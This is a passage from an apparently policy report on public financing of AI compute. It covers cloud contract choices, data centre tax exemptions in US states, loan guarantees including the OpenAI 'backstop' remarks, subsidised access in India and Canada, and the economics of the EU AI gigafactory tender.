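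The purchase has taken longer than planned. DSIT had expected to choose a supplier by 16 March 2026, but it was still consulting possible suppliers in early February, and no award seems to have become public since. It did list a call for cloud access in July, so it may have signed a supplier without announcing it or found cloud time another way. DSIT also extended a contract with outside advisers, worth £498,300, partly to refine its cloud purchasing, according to Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support*. Renting is quicker than building a data centre, but arranging it can still take a ministry a year.

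The most important choice in such a contract is how much capacity to reserve. Suppose reserved accelerators cost £2.50 an hour whether or not anyone uses them, while on-demand ones cost £4 for each hour of use. Reserving another accelerator saves money if it will be busy more than 62.5 percent of the time, which is £2.50 divided by £4. An agency that needs 1,000 accelerators almost always and 2,000 for a few weeks before conference deadlines should reserve about 1,000 and rent the rest on demand. Because on-demand capacity can sell out, an agency with urgent work should reserve more than the amount that minimises cost.

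Short contracts protect a buyer against falling prices but expose it to rising ones. The buyer can soften the effect of a price rise by splitting its purchases into four one-year contracts that expire three months apart. If the price then jumps from $1.70 to $2.35, as the price of one-year H100 contracts did between October 2025 and March 2026, the buyer's average price rises to only $1.86 at the first renewal and $2.03 at the second. That gives the buyer half a year to ask for more money or cut back. If prices fall, it benefits just as gradually.

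In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government suggested a more ambitious solution. It noted that companies that need large amounts of compute must often sign long contracts with the biggest cloud providers, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. It proposed spot and forward markets for compute, like those for oil and wheat. Buyers on a spot market pay today's price for immediate use, while those on a forward market agree today on the price of a later delivery. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, no such market for compute existed at the time.

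A research agency could use a forward contract to fix its costs without committing for five years. Suppose it agrees in January to buy a million hours the following January at €2.50 each. If the market price has risen to €4 by then, it saves €1.5 million. If the price has fallen to €1.50, it pays €1 million more than it would have at the market price. On average the agency shouldn't expect to save anything, but it knows how many hours its budget will buy. Forward prices would also help governments that never trade, because they would show what buyers and sellers expect compute to cost in a year or two.

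Oil and wheat come in standard grades, but the network, reliability and support that come with an hour on an H100 vary by provider. Traders would first have to agree on what counts as a standard hour. They would also need a trusted price index, and the trackers of 2026 sometimes differed on whether rents were rising. Governments could help by publishing the prices they pay and using the same technical definitions in their own contracts.

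Many forward contracts in other markets are settled by paying the price difference instead of delivering goods. That would suit an agency worried about its budget, but it would do little for one that needs 500 accelerators on a certain date, since money does not help when every provider has sold out. Such an agency needs a contract that requires the seller to deliver the machines and sets a penalty high enough that the seller won't pay it and rent them to someone else.

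## Grants, tax relief, guarantees and subsidised access

A government can also leave the buying to others and support compute through grants, tax relief, loan guarantees or subsidised access. These four forms differ mainly in how a fall in chip prices affects public finances and how quickly the government can stop paying.

| Form of support | Who gets the money, and when | If chip prices fall | How the government can stop |
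|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The builder, before or during construction | The government has already paid the old price for its share | Withhold instalments it hasn't paid yet |
| Tax relief | The builder, with each purchase of equipment | The state gives up less tax on new purchases, and owners bear the loss on old chips | Change the law for later purchases |
| Loan guarantee | The lender, after a default | Defaults become more likely and the chips cover less of the debt | Refuse new guarantees, while old ones run until the loan ends |
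| Subsidised access | The provider, as people use the hours | The same budget buys more hours, if prices follow the market | Approve no more users |

### Grants

A grant for chips, like a purchase, can come too early, because the same capacity will probably need a smaller grant a year later. Paying in instalments, for instance as the machines start to serve users, at least lets the government keep the unpaid instalments if the project fails.

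Grants for land, roads and power lines carry less of this risk, because a factory may be able to use the site if no data centre comes. Virginia, which has the world's largest data centre market, gives local governments grants to prepare industrial sites. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a review by the state legislature's audit commission, recommends making clear that data centre sites qualify. Mecklenburg County attracted Microsoft mainly because it had already identified a suitable site when the company came looking.

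Virginia also tried tax relief to bring data centres to its poorer areas. In 2020 it lowered the requirements there to 10 jobs and $75 million of investment, but JLARC reports that very few have qualified. Many of these areas lack high-voltage lines or large flat sites near them, and tax relief doesn't help a company that can't get power.

### What tax exemptions cost American states

In 2024, 34 American states exempted data centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia has had a statewide exemption since 2010. To qualify there, a data centre's owner normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption also covers replacement equipment, so the state gives up tax again every time the owner buys new chips.

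Virginia's sales and use tax exemption for data centers saved companies $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year. By 2025 the savings had reached $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Both figures include local taxes and rely on the companies' own reports. The state's share of the 2023 figure was $683 million, while Virginia's next largest business incentive cost $74 million.

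The cost grew so fast because the exemption, unlike a grant, has no set budget. Its cost depends on how much equipment companies buy. Texas expected to lose $130 million in fiscal 2025 and lost over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg. Georgia raised its forecast for fiscal 2026 by 664 percent to $2.5 billion, according to a Good Jobs First report cited by AutoInformed, which implies an earlier forecast of about $330 million.

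Good Jobs First is a watchdog group that wants to end these exemptions. Its report *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) warned that rapid growth was making states' cost estimates unreliable. A year later the group found that 14 states did not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Without that figure, legislators in those states can't tell whether the exemption is worth its price.

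The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling the exemptions subsidies. Its *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that exempting servers is ordinary treatment because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. This is a fair argument for exempting every company's servers, but a weaker defence of Virginia's rule, because a company whose data centre is too small to qualify pays the tax on the same equipment.

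### Would the data centres have come anyway?

Two official Virginia estimates of the revenue returned per dollar of the exemption differ mainly because only one includes local taxes. JLARC calculates a return of 48 cents, counting only the state's revenue and its share of the cost. The Department of Taxation's report gives $1.70. It also counts local taxes, which make up about two thirds of the revenue in the department's model.

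Whether Virginia gains depends on how much of the investment the exemption caused, which neither ratio measures. A waived tax is a loss only if the company would have bought the equipment in Virginia anyway. In the department's model, two years of data centre investment bring in $5.3 billion of other state and local taxes over five years, while the exemption waives $3.2 billion. Virginia loses $3.2 billion if all of that investment would have come without the exemption, and gains $5.3 billion if none would have. It breaks even if about 38 percent of the investment came because of the exemption. For the state budget alone, the threshold is about 58 percent, assuming the state still bears the same share of the cost as in 2023.

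The department assumes 90 percent, a figure from a 2019 JLARC review that would make the exemption a clear success. In its 2024 report, JLARC wrote that nobody can determine precisely how much the exemption matters to location decisions. It relied on company representatives, who called the exemption a key consideration but have an obvious interest in saying so.

In fiscal 2025 the exemption was worth about 4 percent of the companies' total investment in Virginia. At that rate, it would be worth €200 million on a €5 billion site. Paying €0.05 more per kilowatt-hour for electricity would cost a 150-megawatt site about as much in three years. The exemption could still sway a company choosing between two states with similar power prices, and all of Virginia's neighbours offer one. JLARC points out that the only large American markets without such relief, in California and northern New Jersey,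 are smaller than their locations would suggest. But California's expensive land and electricity may also help explain this.

Competition between states makes the exemption look better to each state than it is for the country. Virginia and its neighbours may each be right that they would lose data centres to one another without the exemption, but most of those data centres would still be built somewhere in the United States. A national government that copied the exemption could therefore expect much less additional investment than Virginia does.

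### How states cut back in 2026

Many states reconsidered their exemptions in 2026, but only 61 of that year's 262 state bills on data centres dealt with incentives, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). Most of the others covered energy, the environment and transparency.

Arizona paused its tax exemption for data centres through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium. Pennsylvania's House voted with bipartisan support to revoke the state's exemption (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026), but that vote alone does not change the law. North Carolina began taxing the electricity that data centres use and left its other exemptions unchanged (Mondaq, *NCDOR Important Notice*, 2026).

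Washington State made the most useful change. From July 2026 it stopped exempting replacement servers and refurbished data centres, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). If a company buys $200 million of equipment for a new site and replaces it at the same price after five and ten years, a full exemption from the state's 6.5 percent tax waives $39 million, while an exemption for only the first purchase waives $13 million. The state still offers a tax break to companies choosing a site, but no longer subsidises every new generation of chips. This fits JLARC's finding that most of the economic benefit comes from construction.

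Opponents said the law would drive data centres to Oregon, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1*. That argument weakened somewhat in March, when Oregon suspended its own tax breaks for a year. If enough states cut their tax breaks together, none loses much business to the others.

Virginia's legislature considered ending its exemption in December 2026 but kept it until 2035. It also taxed data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, so the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the tax adds less than two cents to the cost of an hour of compute, so it is unlikely to drive data centres away.

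Repealing data center tax exemptions could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7 percent, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). Judging by Virginia's figures, the increase there would be closer to 4 percent, but the effect is larger in states with higher tax rates.

A legislature can vote at any time to end an exemption for future purchases. But data centre companies typically compare sites by their costs over 15 to 20 years, so an exemption they expect to lose soon has less influence on where they build. Virginia's 2035 expiry date already weakens the incentive for a company choosing a site today. JLARC suggests a partial exemption from 2035 to 2050, which would cost less than extending the full exemption and still give companies some tax relief to include in their long-term plans.

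### What a loan guarantee costs

A guarantee can look free because the government pays nothing when it signs. Its expected cost is the amount guaranteed, multiplied by the chance of default and by the share of the loan that the lender can't recover. If a company borrows $10 billion, has a 20 percent chance of defaulting and the lender would recover 40 percent, the expected cost is

$10 billion × 0.20 × 0.60 = $1.2 billion

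The $1.2 billion is an expected cost, based on an 80 percent chance that the government pays nothing and a 20 percent chance that it pays $6 billion. A finance ministry should set aside the $1.2 billion when it signs the guarantee, or charge the borrower a fee of that size, because otherwise a guarantee will always look cheaper than a grant.

Recovery is hard to predict for compute because the lender's security is mostly chips. A data centre company is most likely to default when rents fall, which is also when chips sell for less. Using the average resale price of the past few years would therefore understate the loss. If recovery falls from 40 to 15 percent in a slump, the expected cost rises to $1.7 billion.

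Spreading the guarantee over many companies reduces risk less than it would with other loans. Guaranteeing $1 billion for each of ten borrowers is safer than guaranteeing $10 billion for one if the borrowers' troubles are unrelated, but a fall in rents would hurt all ten.

The size of the loan relative to the value of the chips matters too. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of accelerators and defaults after two years without repaying anything. If the chips lose 23 percent of their value each year, they are then worth $5.9 billion. A lender that financed 70 percent of the purchase is short by $1.1 billion, while one that financed 90 percent is short by $3.1 billion. Raising the loan by less than a third nearly triples the loss, and the larger debt also makes default more likely.

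A government can limit its exposure by guaranteeing only part of a loan, so the lender still has a reason to check the borrower. It can also require the borrower to repay faster than the chips lose value and to pledge land and power connections as security. It usually can't withdraw a guarantee once the lender has relied on it.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres (Lehane). It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as transformers and metals, but did not ask for guarantees on its own data centres.

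On 5 November, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further, telling a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee would lower the cost of financing and "increase the loan to value", meaning companies could borrow more against the same chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. One of her reasons was that nobody knows how long AI data centres will last, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). The uncertainty that makes private lenders cautious would also make the guarantee expensive for taxpayers.

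Friar retracted the remark that evening and wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place, according to a wire report carried by the radio station WMBD.

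Altman posted his denial after Sacks posted, according to Storyboard18. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He also raised the idea of a national reserve of computing power in the same post.

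According to Common Dreams, Altman said in an interview released that Thursday that he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort" because of the industry's economic importance. That made the denial less reassuring, because lenders who believe him may lend to the largest AI companies on easier terms, while the government gets no fee for the risk. A public refusal such as Sacks's helps only as long as lenders believe it. Warren (2026), a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, adds that he had not rejected guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. Sacks had also not answered her request for a commitment.

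Altman still wanted the wider tax credit, which he called "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to Business Day (2025). The two do differ, but the credit could cost taxpayers more. It pays 35 percent, so $10 billion of qualifying investment would cost the government $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeds. Guaranteeing a $10 billion loan would cost $1.2 billion on average under the assumptions above. But the credit's cost per project is known, and investors bear the loss if a data centre fails.

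### Federal loans went to power instead

No federal guarantee for OpenAI's data centres seems to have followed, but the government has lent heavily to companies that will supply data centres with electricity. In February 2026 the Energy Department agreed to lend $26.5 billion to two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company for power plants and transmission lines. The loans should save over $300 million a year in interest, according to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*. In June the administration announced $17.5 billion in loans to buy components for ten large nuclear reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026). In July the grid company AEP Texas got a loan of up to $3.3 billion, partly to serve data centres, according to Rigzone's *AEP Texas Secures $3.26B DOE Loan* (2026).

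These loans are much safer for taxpayers than loans against chips, because power lines last for decades, other customers can use them, and regulators let utilities recover their costs through electricity bills. The 2025 law behind the Energy Department's programme kept a ceiling of $250 billion for loans but added only $1 billion for expected losses and administration. At the 12 percent expected loss in the example above, $1 billion would cover about $8 billion of loans. A programme built for utilities could not lend much against AI hardware without a far larger reserve.

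JLARC warns that if a utility builds for data centres that never open, its other customers, including households, may have to pay for the unused equipment. Even if the data centres open, a typical household served by Virginia's largest utility could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, not counting inflation.

The reactors should start supplying power in the mid-2030s, after today's accelerators have been replaced at least once, so they will not ease the 2026 shortage. The only two large reactors the United States has built from scratch in recent decades were years late and billions of dollars over budget.

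The US government is also preparing to finance AI hardware abroad. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has started a programme for packages of chips, data centre equipment and software. The bank is allowed to have up to $135 billion outstanding and had used about $34 billion, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. By mid-2026, the bank had not named any customers for the programme, and the administration had not published interest rates or loan periods. The length of the loans will matter most. A ten-year loan secured on chips that last five years would leave the bank with no useful security for half the term. If the borrower defaulted before then, the bank would have to recover the chips from another country.

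### Paying for users' hours

Subsidised access avoids most of these problems because the government pays only for computing that someone uses. India and Canada have tried it with private providers.

India's government agrees prices with cloud companies and pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. That average includes weaker chips, so it isn't comparable with the going rate for an H100. The start-up Sarvam received one of the largest allocations, 4,096 H100s for six months, and in early 2026 it released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Those models are a concrete result, but neither they nor the number of GPUs on offer shows much about how smaller users fared.

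Canada's AI Compute Access Fund has up to C$300 million for small and medium-sized companies and pays between C$100,000 and C$5 million per project. If every project received the maximum, the fund would support only 60. It covers up to two thirds of the cost of compute from Canadian providers and half the cost from foreign ones. A company therefore pays a third of a Canadian provider's price but half of a foreign provider's, so the Canadian provider can charge 50 percent more and still cost the company the same. Part of the money meant for AI companies may therefore support domestic cloud companies, which can be a reasonable aim but means fewer hours of compute for the same budget.

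Who bears a price change depends on whether the government promises computing hours or money. If it gives a researcher a voucher for 10,000 GPU-hours and the rate rises from $1.70 to $2.35, as one-year H100 contracts did in the winter of 2025–26, the government's cost rises from $17,000 to $23,500. If the voucher is for $17,000, the researcher gets about 7,200 hours instead. An agency could promise hours to projects already under way, so that a price rise doesn't cut them short, and money to new ones, to protect its budget.

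Subsidies can also raise rental prices during a shortage. When every provider has sold out, discounts for some customers only change who gets the chips, and providers may keep part of the subsidy by charging more. Agreeing prices in advance, as India does, limits this, as long as providers don't prefer customers who pay more.

Subsidised access is the easiest of the four to end, because the government can stop approving new users and let existing projects finish. Governments therefore rarely commit to it for more than a year or two. A programme this easy to stop gives nobody a reason to build a data centre, so it suits a country where private capacity already exists but some users can't afford it.

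### Asking for something in return

A government can attach conditions to its support if companies want the support enough to accept them. About 90 percent of Virginia's data centre industry uses the tax exemption, so JLARC suggests attaching requirements on energy use or noise to it. The exemption's current conditions concern jobs and investment. A typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has only about 50 full-time workers, so a job requirement brings the public little benefit.

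The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed that the government help AI data centres get permits and energy faster in exchange for their owners protecting them better against spies and thieves. Companies have their own reasons to guard their models, but they probably spend too little on security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

The offer could attract developers because delay is expensive. A 150-megawatt site holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which at $2.50 an hour each would earn up to $1.1 billion in six months, before costs. A developer who gets power half a year earlier can afford much more security, and the government spends almost nothing.

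The trade is harder to enforce than a grant paid in instalments, because the government has given most of what it promised once the site has its permit and power. It could make permission to operate depend on regular inspections, including attempted break-ins by outside experts, and set fines for failures. It also has to avoid asking so much that developers go to a country with weaker rules, since a poorly protected data centre abroad would be the worst outcome for security.

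A government can also ask for a share of the profits. In 2025 the American government converted $8.9 billion of support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of nearly 10 percent, and in a letter that October Lehane welcomed the government's investment in the rare-earth company MP Materials. Such stakes address the complaint that taxpayers bear the losses while investors keep the gains. In the example of the $10 billion guarantee, the government has a 20 percent chance of losing $6 billion, so to break even on average it would need to earn $1.5 billion if the company survives.

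Shares in the borrower would do little to offset the government's loss on a loan guarantee, because they would be nearly worthless in the years when it had to pay the lender. Owning them could also make the government a worse regulator and customer. A ministry that owns part of a cloud company earns more when public agencies pay high prices for compute, and loses money when a safety rule delays the company's next data centre. A fixed guarantee fee, paid in advance, would cover the expected loss without giving the government a financial interest in compute prices or safety rules.

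## Guaranteed purchases of computing time: the EU gigafactory tender

Banks are reluctant to lend to a data centre that has no customers yet. An off-take agreement with a government promises the developer income that doesn't depend on finding other users, which makes a loan easier to get. In the EU's gigafactory tender, public buyers pay only once a site works, so the consortium that builds it has to raise the money to cover its costs until then.

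### How a promise to buy becomes a loan

Money that arrives later is worth less to a developer, who has to borrow in the meantime. The yearly payment A that equals a sum S paid upfront, at interest rate r over n years, is

A = S × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 8 percent interest, €200 million paid upfront is worth the same as five yearly payments of about €50 million, or about €250 million in total. The extra €50 million is interest.

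A state can usually borrow for less than a developer. At 3 percent, it could borrow the €200 million, pay it out as a grant at the start and repay €43.7 million a year, which is €32 million less in total than it would pay under an off-take agreement. In return for the extra €32 million, the agreement protects the state, which pays nothing if the site never opens. On these figures, the agreement is cheaper than a grant if the chance of that failure is above about 13 percent, assuming that the state would lose the whole grant.

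The contract also limits how much a bank will lend against it. Suppose the bank wants the yearly income to be 1.3 times the loan payments. A large gigafactory can expect €80 million a year in firm public payments, half from the EU and half from its host state. That supports loan payments of €61.5 million a year, enough for a five-year loan of about €259 million at 6 percent. The loan would be smaller if the public payments also had to cover electricity and staff. To receive these payments in full, the consortium has to spend at least €1.18 billion on computing equipment. The public contract alone can therefore finance at most about 22 percent of the equipment, and the consortium needs other customers or its shareholders' money for the rest.

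Safer income can also make the rest of a project's funding cheaper. A project's cost of capital is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each provides. Suppose lenders would cover 40 percent of a €1 billion project at 8 percent interest, and shareholders would cover the rest for a 15 percent return. The average is 12.2 percent. If a public contract makes lenders willing to cover 60 percent at 6.5 percent interest, and shareholders still require 15 percent, the average falls to 9.9 percent. To recover its cost and pay these returns over five years, the project then has to earn €263 million a year instead of €279 million.

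That is a saving of less than 6 percent. For an asset whose cost investors can recover over 20 years, such as a power plant, the same fall in the cost of capital would cut the required income by 14 percent. Investors in chips have to recover their money within a few years, so most of what they charge is repayment and little is interest. A public contract helps a data centre most when no bank would otherwise lend to it.

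### What the tender offers

The tender has one lot for medium-sized sites and one for large ones. The amended EuroHPC regulation, in force since January, caps the EU's share of equipment costs at 17 percent and requires states to contribute at least as much as the EU.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity in Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
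| Minimum capacity in Phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 |
| Indicative power in Phase 1 | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Equipment spending needed to get all the firm EU money | €588 million | €1.18 billion |
| Equipment spending needed to get all the EU money in both phases | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion |

The last row follows from the 17 percent limit. A large site that costs €5 billion including buildings, in line with EuroHPC JU's estimate, cannot spend €5.9 billion on equipment, so it would not receive the full €1 billion from the EU.

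The minimum capacities look larger than they are because each newer chip counts as several H100s. EuroHPC JU counts each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system as 7.26 H100s, so a large site needs about 5,500 of these chips in Phase 1. Assuming each chip costs €80,000, including its share of the network and storage, the equipment costs €441 million, and the limit cuts the EU's payments from €200 million to €75 million. To get the full €200 million, the consortium would have to install about 107,000 H100-equivalents at once, more than the minimum for Phase 2.

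Fakti.bg's sources complained that the public money covers only chips. In an earlier guidance note, EuroHPC JU defined the equipment more broadly, to include storage, networks, racks, their cooling and power systems, and software.

The five years of payments start when the site passes a technical audit, at most 18 months after signing. Each consortium names its own opening date in its bid.

Public buyers will split the computing time they buy at a medium site equally between managed platforms for developers and finished AI services. At a large site the split is 60 to 40. Buyers may deviate from these splits by up to 10 percent in the first contract and choose a new mix in later ones. Bidders who complained about an equal split between training and inference may have misread this rule, which covers only publicly bought time and divides it by type of service.

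The buyers share the machine with commercial customers, and the consortium only has to make its best effort to free a single large block of chips for a heavy job. A ministry that wants to train a national language model on thousands of chips at once should ask for a stronger promise before it signs.

### A firm phase and a conditional one

Only the €1 billion of EU money for Phase 1 is firm. Phase 2 could add €4 billion, but that depends on the next EU budget and on lawmakers setting up a successor to EuroHPC JU. It also requires a new financing decision and yearly approval of the funds, and the consortia must have met their obligations. Once the money is available, a consortium has up to 12 months to expand its site.

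Waiting for the budget keeps the EU from overcommitting, but it leaves the bidders with much of the risk. They must submit a binding plan to reach the full size, and EuroHPC JU asks for agreements on enough grid power for the full-sized site. Their business plans must assume that all the Phase 2 money will arrive. For a large site, they must plan on €2 billion of public purchases when only €400 million is firm. A bank will probably base its lending on the €400 million.

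Phase 2 may also be short. The framework contract covers both phases and, for a consortium that signs in mid-2027, ends around the end of 2033. If Phase 2 money becomes available at the start of 2029 and the expansion takes a year, only four years remain to use the new chips, unless the later purchase contracts can outlast the framework. The EU would then have to spend up to €800 million at a large site over those four years, or €200 million a year, compared with €40 million a year in Phase 1.

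### How EuroHPC JU will score the bids

A bid must first earn at least 60 out of 100 points for quality. Technical merit and financial feasibility each count for 40 percent of this score, and expected impact counts for 20 percent. For bids that pass, the quality score makes up half of the final score, the size of the site and its services a quarter, and the price a quarter.

To compare prices for different chips, EuroHPC JU divides the hourly price of a chip by its performance in H100s. A Vera Rubin chip at €9 an hour works out at €1.24 per H100-equivalent, so it beats a B300 at €4, which works out at €1.32. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and every other bid gets

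100 × lowest price / bidder's price

The tender's scoring gives bidders a weak incentive to bid low, although overpaying is the main risk of the purchase. A consortium that charges 20 percent more than the cheapest bidder scores 83 out of 100 on price, which lowers its final score by only about 4 points. A large site can make up those points by starting with 65,000 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000. A bidder that charges twice the lowest price loses only 12.5 points.

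The competition may also be weak. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should be in at least seven countries. Even the highest-scoring bid cannot win without a firm funding commitment from its host state, and a state may have enough money for only one site. A consortium may therefore win because its government found the money, while a better one elsewhere goes onto a reserve list. EuroHPC JU can draw on that list for 12 months and can extend this period to up to 24 months.

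The comparison also depends heavily on the performance scores, which come from vendors' specifications. A B300 on its own counts as 3.02 H100s, less than the older B200 at 3.20. Each chip in the GB300 NVL72, a rack of linked chips of the same generation, counts as 4.55. A bidder who uses the rack can therefore charge about 50% more per chip than one who uses separate B300s and get the same price score. A large training job that uses the whole rack may get the extra speed, but a user who needs a single chip may get much less of it.

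A single score cannot show how fast a chip will run every kind of work. If a chip with a score of 7.26 runs a university's programs only five times as fast as an H100, the university pays 45 percent more for its work than it would if the chip ran them 7.26 times as fast. EuroHPC JU also asks for results on standard industry tests of training and inference, but these count for only 3 of the 100 final points. Bidders must accept the scoring method without legal challenge. Public buyers could still run their own common tasks on each type of chip and use the results to decide where to buy time in later contracts.

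### A fair price for five years

The EU will buy computing time at prices agreed in advance. To judge whether such a price is fair, a buyer needs a forecast of the market. Suppose the market rate falls 25 percent a year, starting from €1 in the first year of operation. It is then €0.75 in the second year, €0.56 in the third, €0.42 in the fourth and €0.32 in the fifth. The average is

(1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32) / 5 = 0.61

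A fair level price is therefore about 61 percent of the first-year price. The buyer pays less than the market rate in the first two years and nearly twice the market rate in the fifth. A seller who pays 8 percent interest would want about 64 percent, because the years when it receives less than the market rate come first.

The fair level price depends heavily on the forecast. It is 82 percent of the first-year price if market prices fall 10 percent a year, and 122 percent if they rise 10 percent a year.

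The first year of operation may also be two years after the bid. If prices fall 25 percent a year in those two years too, the fair level price is 34 percent of the rate on the day of the bid. If that rate is assumed to be €2.50 an hour for an H100-equivalent, the fair price is €0.86. A bid of €1.50 would be 40 percent below the rate on the day of the bid, but public buyers would pay about 75 percent more than the fair price.

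Few bidders would offer €0.86 after the price rises of 2026. A consortium's price risk is greatest between bidding and ordering its chips, because once it has ordered them it knows most of its costs. It will add a margin for that risk. It also has a reason not to bid too low, because EU rules let EuroHPC JU reject an abnormally low bid. EuroHPC JU could have reduced the risk by tying the price to a market index until the site opens and fixing it from then on.

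The price determines how much capacity the public gets, because the budget is fixed. At €2.50 an hour, €80 million a year pays for around-the-clock use of about 3,700 H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of a large site's minimum capacity in Phase 1. At €0.86 an hour, it pays for about 27 percent. The real shares will be lower because the EU is also paying for software and support.

### How the price can change in Phase 2

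Bidders don't have to price the unknown chips of Phase 2. EuroHPC JU will take the Phase 1 price per unit of performance, B, and update it with a formula:

new price = 0.8 × B × inflation × cloud rents + 0.2 × B

In the formula, inflation and cloud rents are ratios of the new level to the old one, so 1.04 means a rise of 4 percent. EuroHPC JU also promises that the price per unit of performance will not exceed the original bid. The formula by itself can produce a higher price, so the promise holds only if the contract adds a limit. The table assumes an original price of 100 and a 4 percent rise in producer prices over two years.

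| Change in cloud rents over two years | Market price | Price from the formula | Price with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −75% | 25 | 41 | 41 |
| −50% | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| −25% | 75 | 82 | 82 |
| No change | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| +30% | 130 | 128 | 100 |

With the limit, the consortium bears all of a price rise, while the public buyers get most of the benefit of a price fall. That protects the budget, but bidders can anticipate this and have a reason to start from a higher price.

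The buyers still overpay if the market falls quickly. A fifth of the price never changes, so if rents start at 100 and fall by 75 percent, the buyers would pay 41 when the market price is 25. The formula also sets the price only when a new contract begins, so the gap grows if rents keep falling during a four-year contract. Updating the price every year would fix this, but banks would lend less against payments that can fall every year.

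The inflation measure gives half its weight to energy prices, although electricity makes up only about 6 percent of an hourly rent of €2.50. If energy prices rose 40 percent and nothing else changed, the formula would raise the price by 16 percent, while the cost of an hour would rise by about 2 percent. The limit would keep the price from exceeding the original bid, but an energy shock could still cancel much of the price reduction from a fall in rents.

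The measure of cloud rents has a different weakness: it can change even when no company changes its price. It averages the published on-demand rates of large and specialised cloud companies for three types of accelerator, counting only companies that publish a price at the time. Suppose three companies charge €3, €4 and €8, an average of €5. If the most expensive one stops publishing its rate, the average falls to €3.50, a drop of 30 percent. Comparing only companies that published a price on both dates would solve this.

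### How the plan changed

The EU first planned to provide public support through grants. The draft slides in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025) proposed grants of up to 35 percent of the cost of computing equipment and mentioned guaranteed purchases only as another option. The later guidance note let each consortium choose between an upfront payment and an off-take agreement. Under the plan presented at EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), six weeks before the tender opened, public money would be paid only after a site had passed its acceptance test.

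| Stage | Form of support | Phases and price | Planned opening of the tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2025 | Mainly grants | Up to five sites with over 100,000 chips each | Late 2025 |
| Guidance note | Upfront payment or off-take | No stop between funded phases | February 2026 or later |
| Info session, June 2026 | Payments after acceptance | Two phases, one price for both | — |
| Tender, July 2026 | Off-take only | Phase 2 depends on the next budget, with prices set by formula | Opened 30 July 2026 |

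Under the guidance note, an off-take agreement would have been worth as much as an upfront payment, because EuroHPC JU planned to add the cost of capital to the total. The tender seems to have dropped that addition, since it applies the 17 percent limit to the purchases themselves. If the EU pays €200 million in five equal instalments, a consortium with an 8 percent cost of capital values the payments at €160 million when the site opens. At that discount, public support of 34 percent of equipment costs is worth about 27 percent of those costs.

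The guidance note also ruled out stopping between funded phases. A consortium that won support for two phases would have had to complete both, or it would probably have faced penalties or lost the contract. The tender leaves Phase 2 without secured funding, so the EU can in practice stop after Phase 1 by not providing the money. This lets the EU decide later but makes it harder for bidders to finance a full-sized site.

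Bidders did gain something on price. At the June session, EuroHPC JU still expected them to quote prices for the whole contract, including Phase 2 chips they could not yet identify. A cautious bidder would have added a large margin for that uncertainty, so the formula probably saves public money despite its faults.

### Delays and the first bids

The Commission had received no bids by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, according to sources quoted in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). It moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids at that point is weak evidence of low interest, because large consortia usually submit late. No later count seems to be public.

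On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027. For technical reasons, it also cancelled every draft and bid already in its system, so consortia had to enter them again. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said the large projects were still on track for 3 December, according to Diário de Notícias. El Derecho reports that the deadline for large projects then moved to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

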